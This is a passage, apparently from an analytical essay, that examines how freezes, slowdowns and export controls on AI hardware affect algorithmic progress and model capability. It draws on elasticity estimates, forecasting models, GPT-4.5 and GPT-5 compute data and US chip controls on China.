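The 15 per cent applies only to the long run. On the day of the freeze, laboratories have as many chips as the day before, and algorithms improve just as fast. Progress slows afterwards because ideas get harder to find and research effort no longer grows fast enough to compensate. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1), the decline looks like this:

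| Time since the freeze | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 44% |
| 1 year | 2.0× | 28% |
| 2 years | 1.7× | 22% |
| 5 years | 1.5× | 17% |
| Long run | 1.4× | 15% |

The simple accounting is therefore correct on the first day, but its error grows after that. If λ is 0.5 and the return to research is the same, the decline takes twice as long.

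The result depends heavily on the weights given to staff and compute. If research depended only on staff, 44 per cent of progress would remain with hardware frozen. If it depended only on compute, none would remain in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving staff a weight of one-third leaves about 9 per cent of progress. Staff at leading laboratories are estimated to grow twofold to threefold a year. Faster hiring helps somewhat, as threefold growth with equal weights would leave 20 per cent. To keep algorithms improving threefold a year on frozen hardware, staff would have to grow eightfold every year.

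A cap on only the largest training runs would slow progress less, because laboratories could still buy more chips for experiments. In this example, 44 per cent of progress would continue.

AI systems now do some AI research, which could make progress less dependent on hardware, but their effect on productivity so far seems too small for progress to accelerate without growth in hardware or staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic have reported that the company's Claude models make them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very probably an overestimate.

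Below the threshold, and with constant elasticities, the loop multiplies the growth of effective compute by the same factor with or without a freeze. Progress would be faster in both cases, but with a freeze it would still be only about 15 per cent as fast as without one.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave inference compute of this kind out of their calibration because nobody outside the laboratories knows its share of spending, which they think is still low. As that share grows, a freeze on hardware would increasingly limit the supply of AI researchers as well as experiments.

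### Substitutes and complements

The figure of 15 per cent assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. The next table gives the long-run result for other elasticities, and the immediate slowdown if a laboratory lost four-fifths of its research compute but kept all its staff. Compute and staff again start with equal weight, and the pace of discovery is proportional to research effort.

| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown with five times less research compute | Long-run progress left after a freeze |
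|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 5× | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3× | 0% |
| 1 | 2.2× | 15% |
| 2.58 | 1.8× | 29% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.7× | 29% |

If compute and staff are complements to any degree, frozen compute limits research effort to a fixed maximum. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the growth of algorithmic efficiency then falls towards zero. If they are substitutes, research effort gradually comes to depend mostly on staff and ends up growing as fast as staff does. Even perfect substitution doesn't restore the 44 per cent from the simple accounting, because staff grows more slowly than compute did.

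Over a long period, the elasticity determines whether progress continues or stagnates, but it matters much less just after a moderate cut in compute. This is one reason the elasticity is hard to measure. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by one of the researchers behind the study discussed here, explains a similar difficulty with training compute and algorithmic efficiency. People mostly combine the two in the usual proportions, and close to those proportions every elasticity gives nearly the same prediction.

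### An elasticity from laboratory budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The basic regression is

ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p),

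where w is the average wage and p the price of compute. It also has a constant for each company. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose even faster. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after an allowance for errors in the data. Taken at face value, this means that a laboratory short of compute could make up for much of the shortage with staff.

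Their alternative model starts from the idea that experiments in tiny models may not reveal much about huge ones. What matters in this version is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so research compute E gives way to E/T. As training runs grow, the same chips pay for fewer such experiments. The regression gains a term for training compute:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T.

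The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make frontier experiments and staff strict complements.

A shortcut in the data does much to produce this second result. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at one-third of its spending on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. With E = T/3, the left-hand side of the regression becomes

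ln T − ln L − ln 3.

Training compute is now on both sides of the equation. It grew much faster than staff, so the regression can fit most of the data by giving ln T a coefficient close to 1, and in this model a coefficient of 1 means that σ is zero. That leaves only the staff numbers for the price term to explain. The model fits 98 per cent of the variation, but this is less impressive because most of the variation on one side comes from training compute, which is also on the other.

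The shortcut also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at one-third of a full training run for every company and year. If a company responded to the rising cost of such experiments by running fewer of them and hiring more people, the change would not appear in the data. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

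They also argue that, if the simpler model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate. That test is not very informative here, because an error in a company's compute figure enters both sides of the regression, which would push the price coefficient towards zero even if the simpler model were correct.

The estimate of 2.58 has different problems. Investors became far more enthusiastic about AI while compute got cheaper, and the regression attributes the resulting chip purchases to the lower price. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. One estimate is near zero and the other is well above 1, so the study barely narrows the range of possible elasticities. Whitfill and Wu present both results with caution.

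A later estimate suggests that the fixed one-third ratio of research compute to training compute may be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite Josh You of Epoch AI, who found that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments took 90 per cent. These figures imply a ratio of nine, which is 27 times as high. Other researchers have estimated similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because You's 90 per cent includes all training that did not directly contribute to a public product, and the news report may have counted part of that as training.

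An error of the same size in every year would not affect the elasticities in either regression, because the constant would absorb it. The elasticities would be wrong if the ratio changed over time, and Cunningham and colleagues list no time series for it.

A laboratory that uses 90 per cent of its R&D compute for experiments could lose half of the total and still keep its next model's final training run at full size by cutting experiments by 56 per cent. A comparison of models by training compute would then show no effect, but the loss would slow algorithmic progress later.

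### What researchers believe

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers in late 2023 how the past decade's progress would have changed with half as much of any one of five inputs: the fall in the cost of computing, researcher effort, progress in algorithms, funding, and work on datasets. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. But they considered all five inputs important, and the estimates were fairly close. Grace and colleagues see this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress.

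However, respondents considered unequal cuts to the inputs. They imagined researcher effort being halved, but for computing they imagined the cost falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had really fallen 100-fold, for example, it would have fallen only tenfold in the imagined world, leaving compute ten times more expensive. Respondents who followed the wording were therefore considering a much larger loss of compute than of effort, so their answers imply that each halving of compute matters less than the ranking suggests. Many respondents also answered 0 or 100 per cent, and Grace and colleagues suspect they misunderstood the question.

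Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 researchers in universities and companies and concluded that talent is probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. This finding is useful for a government that wants to support AI research in general, but most researchers don't work on the largest models. Much of the progress at the frontier could still come from a few laboratories that need more chips, even if nearly everyone else in the field has a greater need for skilled colleagues.

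Some forecasters have guessed how much algorithmic progress would slow with less compute. One forecaster in the LessWrong discussions estimated that five times less compute, with the same researchers, would make it about two times slower. This calculation uses a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of about 0.5 on compute, which gives a slowdown of √5, or about 2.2 times. An exponent of 0.43, derived from forecasters' answers to a survey, gives 2.0. If AI systems did all the research, the LessWrong forecaster would expect a slowdown of about 3.5 times, because fewer chips would mean fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

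These figures describe the pace just after the cut. If compute then resumed growing fourfold a year from its lower level, research would gradually recover its old growth rate, because the laboratory would still have easier ideas left to find. With the return to research from the worked example, algorithmic efficiency would end up about 2.3 times lower than without the cut, a delay of roughly nine months.

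Cunningham and colleagues propose better ways to answer this question. Laboratories could randomly assign staff and research compute to teams, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. Unlike existing surveys, this one would measure how much the benefit of adding one input depends on having more of the other.

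### The case against a strong bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, considers what would happen if AI systems supplied vast research labour while hardware stayed fixed. One study of American manufacturing estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If this applied to AI research, with labour and hardware weighted equally, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times faster than today. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be two times faster, and with 0.83, about thirty times.

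Forethought thinks a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, because such researchers could optimise every part of the software, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. Conversations with AI researchers informed this judgement, but Forethought accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in the low ceiling.

There are more general reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. It comes from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Most such estimates measure substitution over only about a year, and substitution gets easier once firms have had time to reorganise production. They also account for more workers but not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would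 be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at the company.

Forethought also argues that the amount of compute is the wrong thing to hold fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This argument fails if only experiments near the frontier are useful, since the frontier advances as efficiency improves. But Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not visibly slowed. Cunningham and colleagues report chips growing 3.3-fold a year and training runs growing 4-fold to 5-fold, which would reduce the number of possible near-frontier experiments by roughly a fifth to a third every year.

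This is good evidence against strict complements. It is weaker evidence against milder ones, because staff and total research compute grew quickly in the same years and may have made up for the loss. Abundant AI labour also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by the research organisation METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress flattened out after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than that of human contributors. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task.

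Forethought settles on an elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour of about 0.83 to 1. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI research could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. Even with elasticities in this range, losing four-fifths of a laboratory's research compute would slow its algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, assuming equal weights on compute and labour. The dispute over bottlenecks is about how far additional researchers could get with existing chips, and both sides can agree that fewer chips would slow algorithmic progress.

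## Do the trends still hold when compute growth changes?

A trend in capability is a good basis for forecasts as long as training compute, research compute and staff keep growing together, regardless of which of them causes the progress. The forecast fails when one of them changes on its own, and past data may not show how large the error will be.

Suppose compute for training and experiments has grown fourfold a year, while a capability index has risen 12 points a year. One model attributes the whole rise to compute, either directly or through the research it makes possible. Another attributes 5 points to compute and 7 to researchers whom laboratories would have hired anyway. Both models fit the past data perfectly. Compute growth then slows to twofold a year, half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale.

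| Model | Yearly gain before | Yearly gain after | Total over the next four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute adds 12 points, researchers none | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Compute adds 5 points, researchers 7 | 12 | 9.5 | 38 |

Without the slowdown, both models would have predicted a gain of 48 points. We could not have told them apart with a longer record, because compute growth would still have been constant.

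A trend can also break when methods change. On the combined scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. A line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived around that time.

### A causal model of a slowdown

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker replace the simple extrapolation with a causal model. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and compute also grew exponentially.

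In their model, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to the equation in the first section, with research compute as the only input. Let e be the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when algorithms stay fixed. If training compute and research compute grow at the same rate, then after a short adjustment

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of compute.

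The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/φ represents the better algorithms that more experiments produce. If the model is right, e must have been constant, because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill's team checked whether e is constant, using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted to 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups. The largest models fell slightly below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times more compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer.

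These time horizons are rough. The team inferred most of them from benchmark scores, and tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally would. The result is still reasonable evidence about the direct effect of compute, but it is not evidence that algorithmic progress comes from compute, because algorithms don't vary within a family. The families would show the same straight lines even if algorithms improved at a steady rate regardless of hardware.

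The team's data imply that algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year and laboratories would have found the same algorithms with any amount of hardware, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by 26 per cent. The slowdown would be 50 per cent if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth of compute.

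An appendix adds researchers to the model and gives them two-thirds of the weight in research. Halving compute growth still slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent. Including researchers changes the result so little because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. The team also expects hiring to slow if compute growth slows, since the same investment pays for both.

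### From spending plans to delays

To get dates from the model, the team reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, using tax filings and data from Epoch AI. Converting dollars into FLOP took some guesswork about chips, how fully OpenAI used them, and their prices. For later years, the team used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

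The forecast puts a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept to its old trend. If agents must succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the delay grows from four years to seven.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive one year late and one due in 2032 would arrive four years late. But if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless, the 2032 milestone would be only about 1.4 years late. The length of the delays therefore depends mostly on an assumption about where algorithmic progress comes from, while the growth rates and the slope within families are based on data and the date of the slowdown is based on one company's plans.

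The projected delay also depends on whether the slope stays constant. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits the two families slightly better than a straight line, and it lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. None of these forecasts can be tested well yet, because projected compute barely departs from the old trend before 2028.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

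In 2025, however, the compute used in OpenAI's final training runs departed from its trend. In February the company released GPT-4.5, which it called "our largest and best model for chat yet" (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025). GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that it very likely took less compute to train, the first such fall in the GPT series. Each full generation had previously used about 100 times more compute than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

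Capability moved the other way, with GPT-4.5 currently scoring 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90 per cent interval 134.9 to 139.4) and GPT-5 scoring 150. On the older scale used by Ho and colleagues, the scores are 2.09 and 2.65, a difference of about a year of progress at the frontier. The releases were less than six months apart, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 between May and September of 2024, so its methods were probably older than its release date suggests.

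Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far training compute fell. Published estimates for GPT-4.5 alone differ about sixtyfold. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that figure apparently comes from benchmark scores, so it can't be used to test whether compute improves those scores. The regression by Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷. Estimates of the chips used and the training time suggest a figure in between. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

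OpenAI seems to have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant it to be GPT-5 but didn't see the jump in performance it expected. That need not mean extra compute had stopped improving models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

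But GPT-4.5 should have beaten a trend based on compute alone, because it also benefited from nearly two years of improvements in methods. The slope from the Llama families implies that ten times more compute adds 0.39 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 units above GPT-4, which leaves only 0.10 for all other improvements. Either the extra compute raised capability less than the Llama slope predicts, or OpenAI's methods for models of this kind had improved slowly.

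### Three explanations for the improvement

One explanation is that better algorithms and data produced the gains that used to come from scale. In its essay on software progress, Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause. Scale-dependent methods explain this poorly because their extra gains appear only when compute grows.

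The pattern extends beyond OpenAI's two models. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.91 units above GPT-4. At the Llama slope, tripling compute would add only 0.18 units, about a fifth of that gain. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b is a more extreme case. It used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores 136.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, practically level with GPT-4.5, although its interval is wide and larger models may have helped to train it.

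A different explanation is that laboratories moved compute into post-training and into running the models. Epoch AI reports that until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

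In that example, the developer moves no compute into post-training but gets more from the same $2 million, which makes the gain look more like algorithmic progress. The shift of compute into post-training became important as post-training grew. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, fast enough to overtake a fixed pre-training budget 100 times larger after eight months. It expected this growth to last not much more than a year, because further increases would then require a larger total budget.

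The compute used to run the model is harder to account for, because a reasoning model spends extra compute on every answer. Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's index give a rough estimate of how much reasoning raises a model's score. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained base as V3, and R1 scores 139.7 compared with 133.1 for the original V3. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model, which score 144.8 with reasoning and 139.0 without. The gain is about six points in both cases, roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It combines the effects of more post-training and longer answers, and OpenAI's techniques may add more or less than its rivals'.

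OpenAI could in principle have added reasoning to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it held back because experiments on such a large model would have taken too much time and compute, and because it lacked enough suitable training data while competitors were catching up. The cost of serving customers may also have mattered. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI as calling the model "very large and compute-intensive" and saying it had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI chose a smaller training run partly because compute for experiments was scarce, and the fall in training compute would be a sign that hardware still mattered.

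The remaining explanation is that total compute never fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. The 2024 figure comes from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread $1 billion of research costs over several years. Spending would still have risen if the total were off by a billion dollars or so.

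This last explanation is compatible with the other two, since the extra experiments may have produced the better algorithms, data and post-training. The results from 2025 are strong evidence against forecasting capability from the size of final training runs alone. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a hardware shortage, because OpenAI had more hardware that year than before.

The slowdown model uses total compute for research and training, so its main prediction still holds in 2025. Its simplest formula is less accurate because it assumes that training compute and research compute grow at the same rate. Suppose research takes 90 per cent of the total, λ equals φ, and research compute grows 1.8-fold while training compute stays the same. Total compute then grows 1.72-fold. The simple formula squares this and predicts about threefold growth in effective compute, while the full model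 predicts only 1.8-fold. Whitfill's team derives an error term for this difference and expects it to be small, which may be true over a decade but not over a single year like 2025.

### What is unknown about 2026

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and that it scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI disclosed only that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that they were Grace Blackwell systems, according to a Vietnamese news report, Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*.

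The news site Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that training on 100,000 GPUs lasted 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for the duration. If these figures are right, the run took 216 to 288 million GPU-hours. The estimates for GPT-4.5 imply 86 to 396 million GPU-hours on older, slower chips, so Epoch AI's prediction looks likely to be correct.

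GPU-hours do not convert reliably into FLOP, however. The conversion depends on how busy the chips were and how precisely they stored each number, and OpenAI has published neither. It also depends on how much of the run was reinforcement learning, during which chips spend much of their time generating attempts at problems and usually work less efficiently.

Outsiders can't infer the missing training compute figures from benchmark scores. Epoch AI does not try this even for o1 and o3, because the compute that reasoning models use for each answer changes the relation between training compute and scores. Anyone who extends the regressions to 2026 therefore has to leave out many of the most capable models or guess their training compute.

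## Have chip export controls provided a usable natural experiment?

Laboratories decide how much compute to use, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. US export controls took part of that decision away from Chinese laboratories. Officials in Washington chose which chips could go to China, and they didn't base the choice on how good any laboratory's algorithms were. Whitfill suggested the controls as a possible natural experiment for this reason. So far they haven't provided a usable one, because nobody knows how much they reduced Chinese developers' compute and they also changed several other things that affect capability.

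### What the comparison requires

To serve as an instrument, the controls must change how much compute Chinese laboratories have and affect capability only through that change. Their timing must also be unrelated to other events that helped or hurt Chinese AI.

If all this holds, the effect of compute is a simple ratio. Let ΔC be the change in the logarithm (base 10) of compute that the controls cause, and β the number of index points a model gains from ten times more compute. Capability changes by β × ΔC, so dividing that change by ΔC gives β. Now suppose the controls also change capability by δ through some other route, and the available figures put the change in compute at ΔC* when it was really ΔC. The analyst then gets

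β̂ = (β × ΔC + δ) / ΔC*.

The controls' other effects distort the estimate more when the controls change compute less. Suppose β is 6 and the controls cut compute tenfold, so ΔC is −1 and Chinese models lose 6 points. If the government responds with research grants that add back 3 points, the estimate is 3, half the true value. If the controls only halve compute, ΔC is about −0.3 and the loss is 1.8 points. The same grants then leave Chinese models 1.2 points better than they would have been without controls, and β̂ is about −4, which wrongly implies that more compute makes models worse.

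Efficiency gains prompted by scarce chips are part of compute's total effect, so they count as another route only if we want to estimate the direct effect. Government grants made for political reasons are part of neither effect.

A study also needs a comparison group, because models everywhere improve from year to year. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's improvement from the restricted group's. If Chinese models gained 20 points and American models gained 24, the estimated effect of the controls is −4 points. That estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally fast without the controls. If Chinese models would have gained 3 points more than American models, the true effect is −7 points.

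The experiment also requires that the controls not affect the comparison group, which is doubtful for American laboratories. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell its other customers the chips it can't sell in China. Analysts can allow for this by measuring compute in both countries. If they measure only China's loss, they will overestimate β.

### Controls with many dates

The US government disclosed its first restrictions on high-end AI chips on 1 September 2022 and announced the full policy on 7 October, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). The October rules also covered chipmaking equipment. But the years just before October 2022 were not free of controls. In 2018 the US began pressing the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise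 have received its first one in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips but did the arithmetic for AI as fast as the originals. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that Chinese companies bought about 790,000 of them before the US banned them in October 2023. So for a year, the controls made large training runs harder to engineer without much reducing the arithmetic that a Chinese company could buy. Nvidia's next redesign, the H20, was far slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, so it suited running models better than training them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the US tightened the controls again in December 2024.

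A year later President Trump reversed course and said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application separately. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) included a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers, and a ban on shipments that would reduce the supply available in the US.

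By May, the US had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers reportedly pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August.

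Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time, pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

A study that used export licences to measure compute would go badly wrong, because licences record approvals rather than shipments. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped".

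The Chinese government was limiting chip imports to help domestic chipmakers, and may have limited them most when Chinese companies were managing well without Nvidia. Low imports would then coincide with strong Chinese technology, making chips look less useful than they are. The 2026 licensing policy changed compute partly for reasons related to capability, which a natural experiment is supposed to avoid.

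### What the econometric studies measure

The most detailed published numbers concern trade. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) tracks monthly exports of 32 categories of semiconductor products from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares products and destinations that were subject to US controls with those that were not, over four rounds of rules between June 2020 and November 2023. The model accounts for lasting differences between trade routes and for shocks that affect all trade between two countries in a given month.

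Researchers found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21 per cent. Over the same period, exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66 per cent, or about $11 billion a year. Exports rose by 139 per cent from the European Union and by 65 per cent from Japan. The overall increase became visible about eight months after the controls and persisted.

The design is careful, but a 21 per cent fall in exports does not imply a 21 per cent fall in compute. The trade categories are too broad to separate AI chips from many others, and companies can ship Nvidia's chips directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, without sending them through the US. (Taiwan was the only other exporter whose sales of both chips and equipment to China fell.) Exports are also a yearly flow, while laboratories train on all the chips they have accumulated. If China owned a million chips and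 imported half a million a year, a total ban would cut imports by 100 per cent but leave it with only a third fewer chips after a year than it would have had without the ban. The extra equipment could narrow that gap by helping Chinese factories make chips.

Other studies measure effects on companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to study the finances of firms under US controls, and notes that little evidence on this existed. Bonnet and colleagues cite research which found that Chinese firms under controls reorganised their supply chains and those reliant on American imports became more innovative. These outcomes matter for the economics of sanctions, but model capability can't be inferred from them.

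*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper, addresses the question more directly. It examines AI benchmark results after each phase of the restrictions on Nvidia's chips and reports that performance rose. It also proposes tests of whether developers adapted to the restrictions. The rise alone can't show that they did, because benchmark scores were also rising throughout the period in countries without restrictions. None of these studies provides a credible estimate of how compute affects the capability of Chinese models.

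A study of a different policy suggests a better design. In *Scientific Isolation* (2025), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues examined the China Initiative, a US programme that from 2018 made research collaboration with China harder. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with Chinese researchers who had worked with Europeans. Both groups had the same government and sources of domestic funding, so changes in either could not easily explain differences between the groups. A similar study of chip controls would compare Chinese laboratories that depended heavily on newly restricted chips with those that did not, but it would need data on each laboratory's hardware, which most laboratories keep private.

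### Chinese compute and the capability gap

CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the US would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. China's total consisted of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had redesigned for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from Huawei. Counting chips makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the chips in the US were faster on average. But the count also leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

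The Huawei figure is especially uncertain. CSIS lists those chips as domestic production, but AI Frontiers cites testimony by the US commerce secretary that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. It also reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024. If both claims are right, many of the chips in CSIS's domestic total probably came from Taiwan, so part of China's apparent self-sufficiency resulted from a failure to enforce the controls.

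A more recent paper, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, calculates that H200 sales at the legal maximum would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent, to more than 3.5 times its projected level for 2026. That change would have been large enough to study if it had happened.

National compute totals may be the wrong measure. CSIS argued that China needed only enough chips for one laboratory to match American training runs, and thought it could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips. If so, the controls might sharply reduce the country's total compute without reducing that of its best-supplied laboratory. A study of frontier models would then find no effect, even though smaller Chinese developers had lost a great deal of compute.

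The capability gap seems smaller than the compute gap. In July 2025 AI Frontiers reported no significant difference between Chinese and American models on technical benchmarks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, released that July, scores about 5 points below GPT-5, released in August. The 12 points between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 represent about a year of frontier progress, so a 5-point gap is about five months. This compares only two models on one index, so it is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

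Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. People easily mistake this for the gap between Chinese and American models, because many leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. But American companies release open models too, such as gpt-oss-20b, and a company of any nationality may keep its best model private. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That result may not hold for other models or other kinds of work.

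The effect of the controls depends on where China would have been without them, which the size of the gap doesn't show. A five-month gap could mean that China would have been five months behind anyway, or that the controls stopped it from taking the lead.

### DeepSeek

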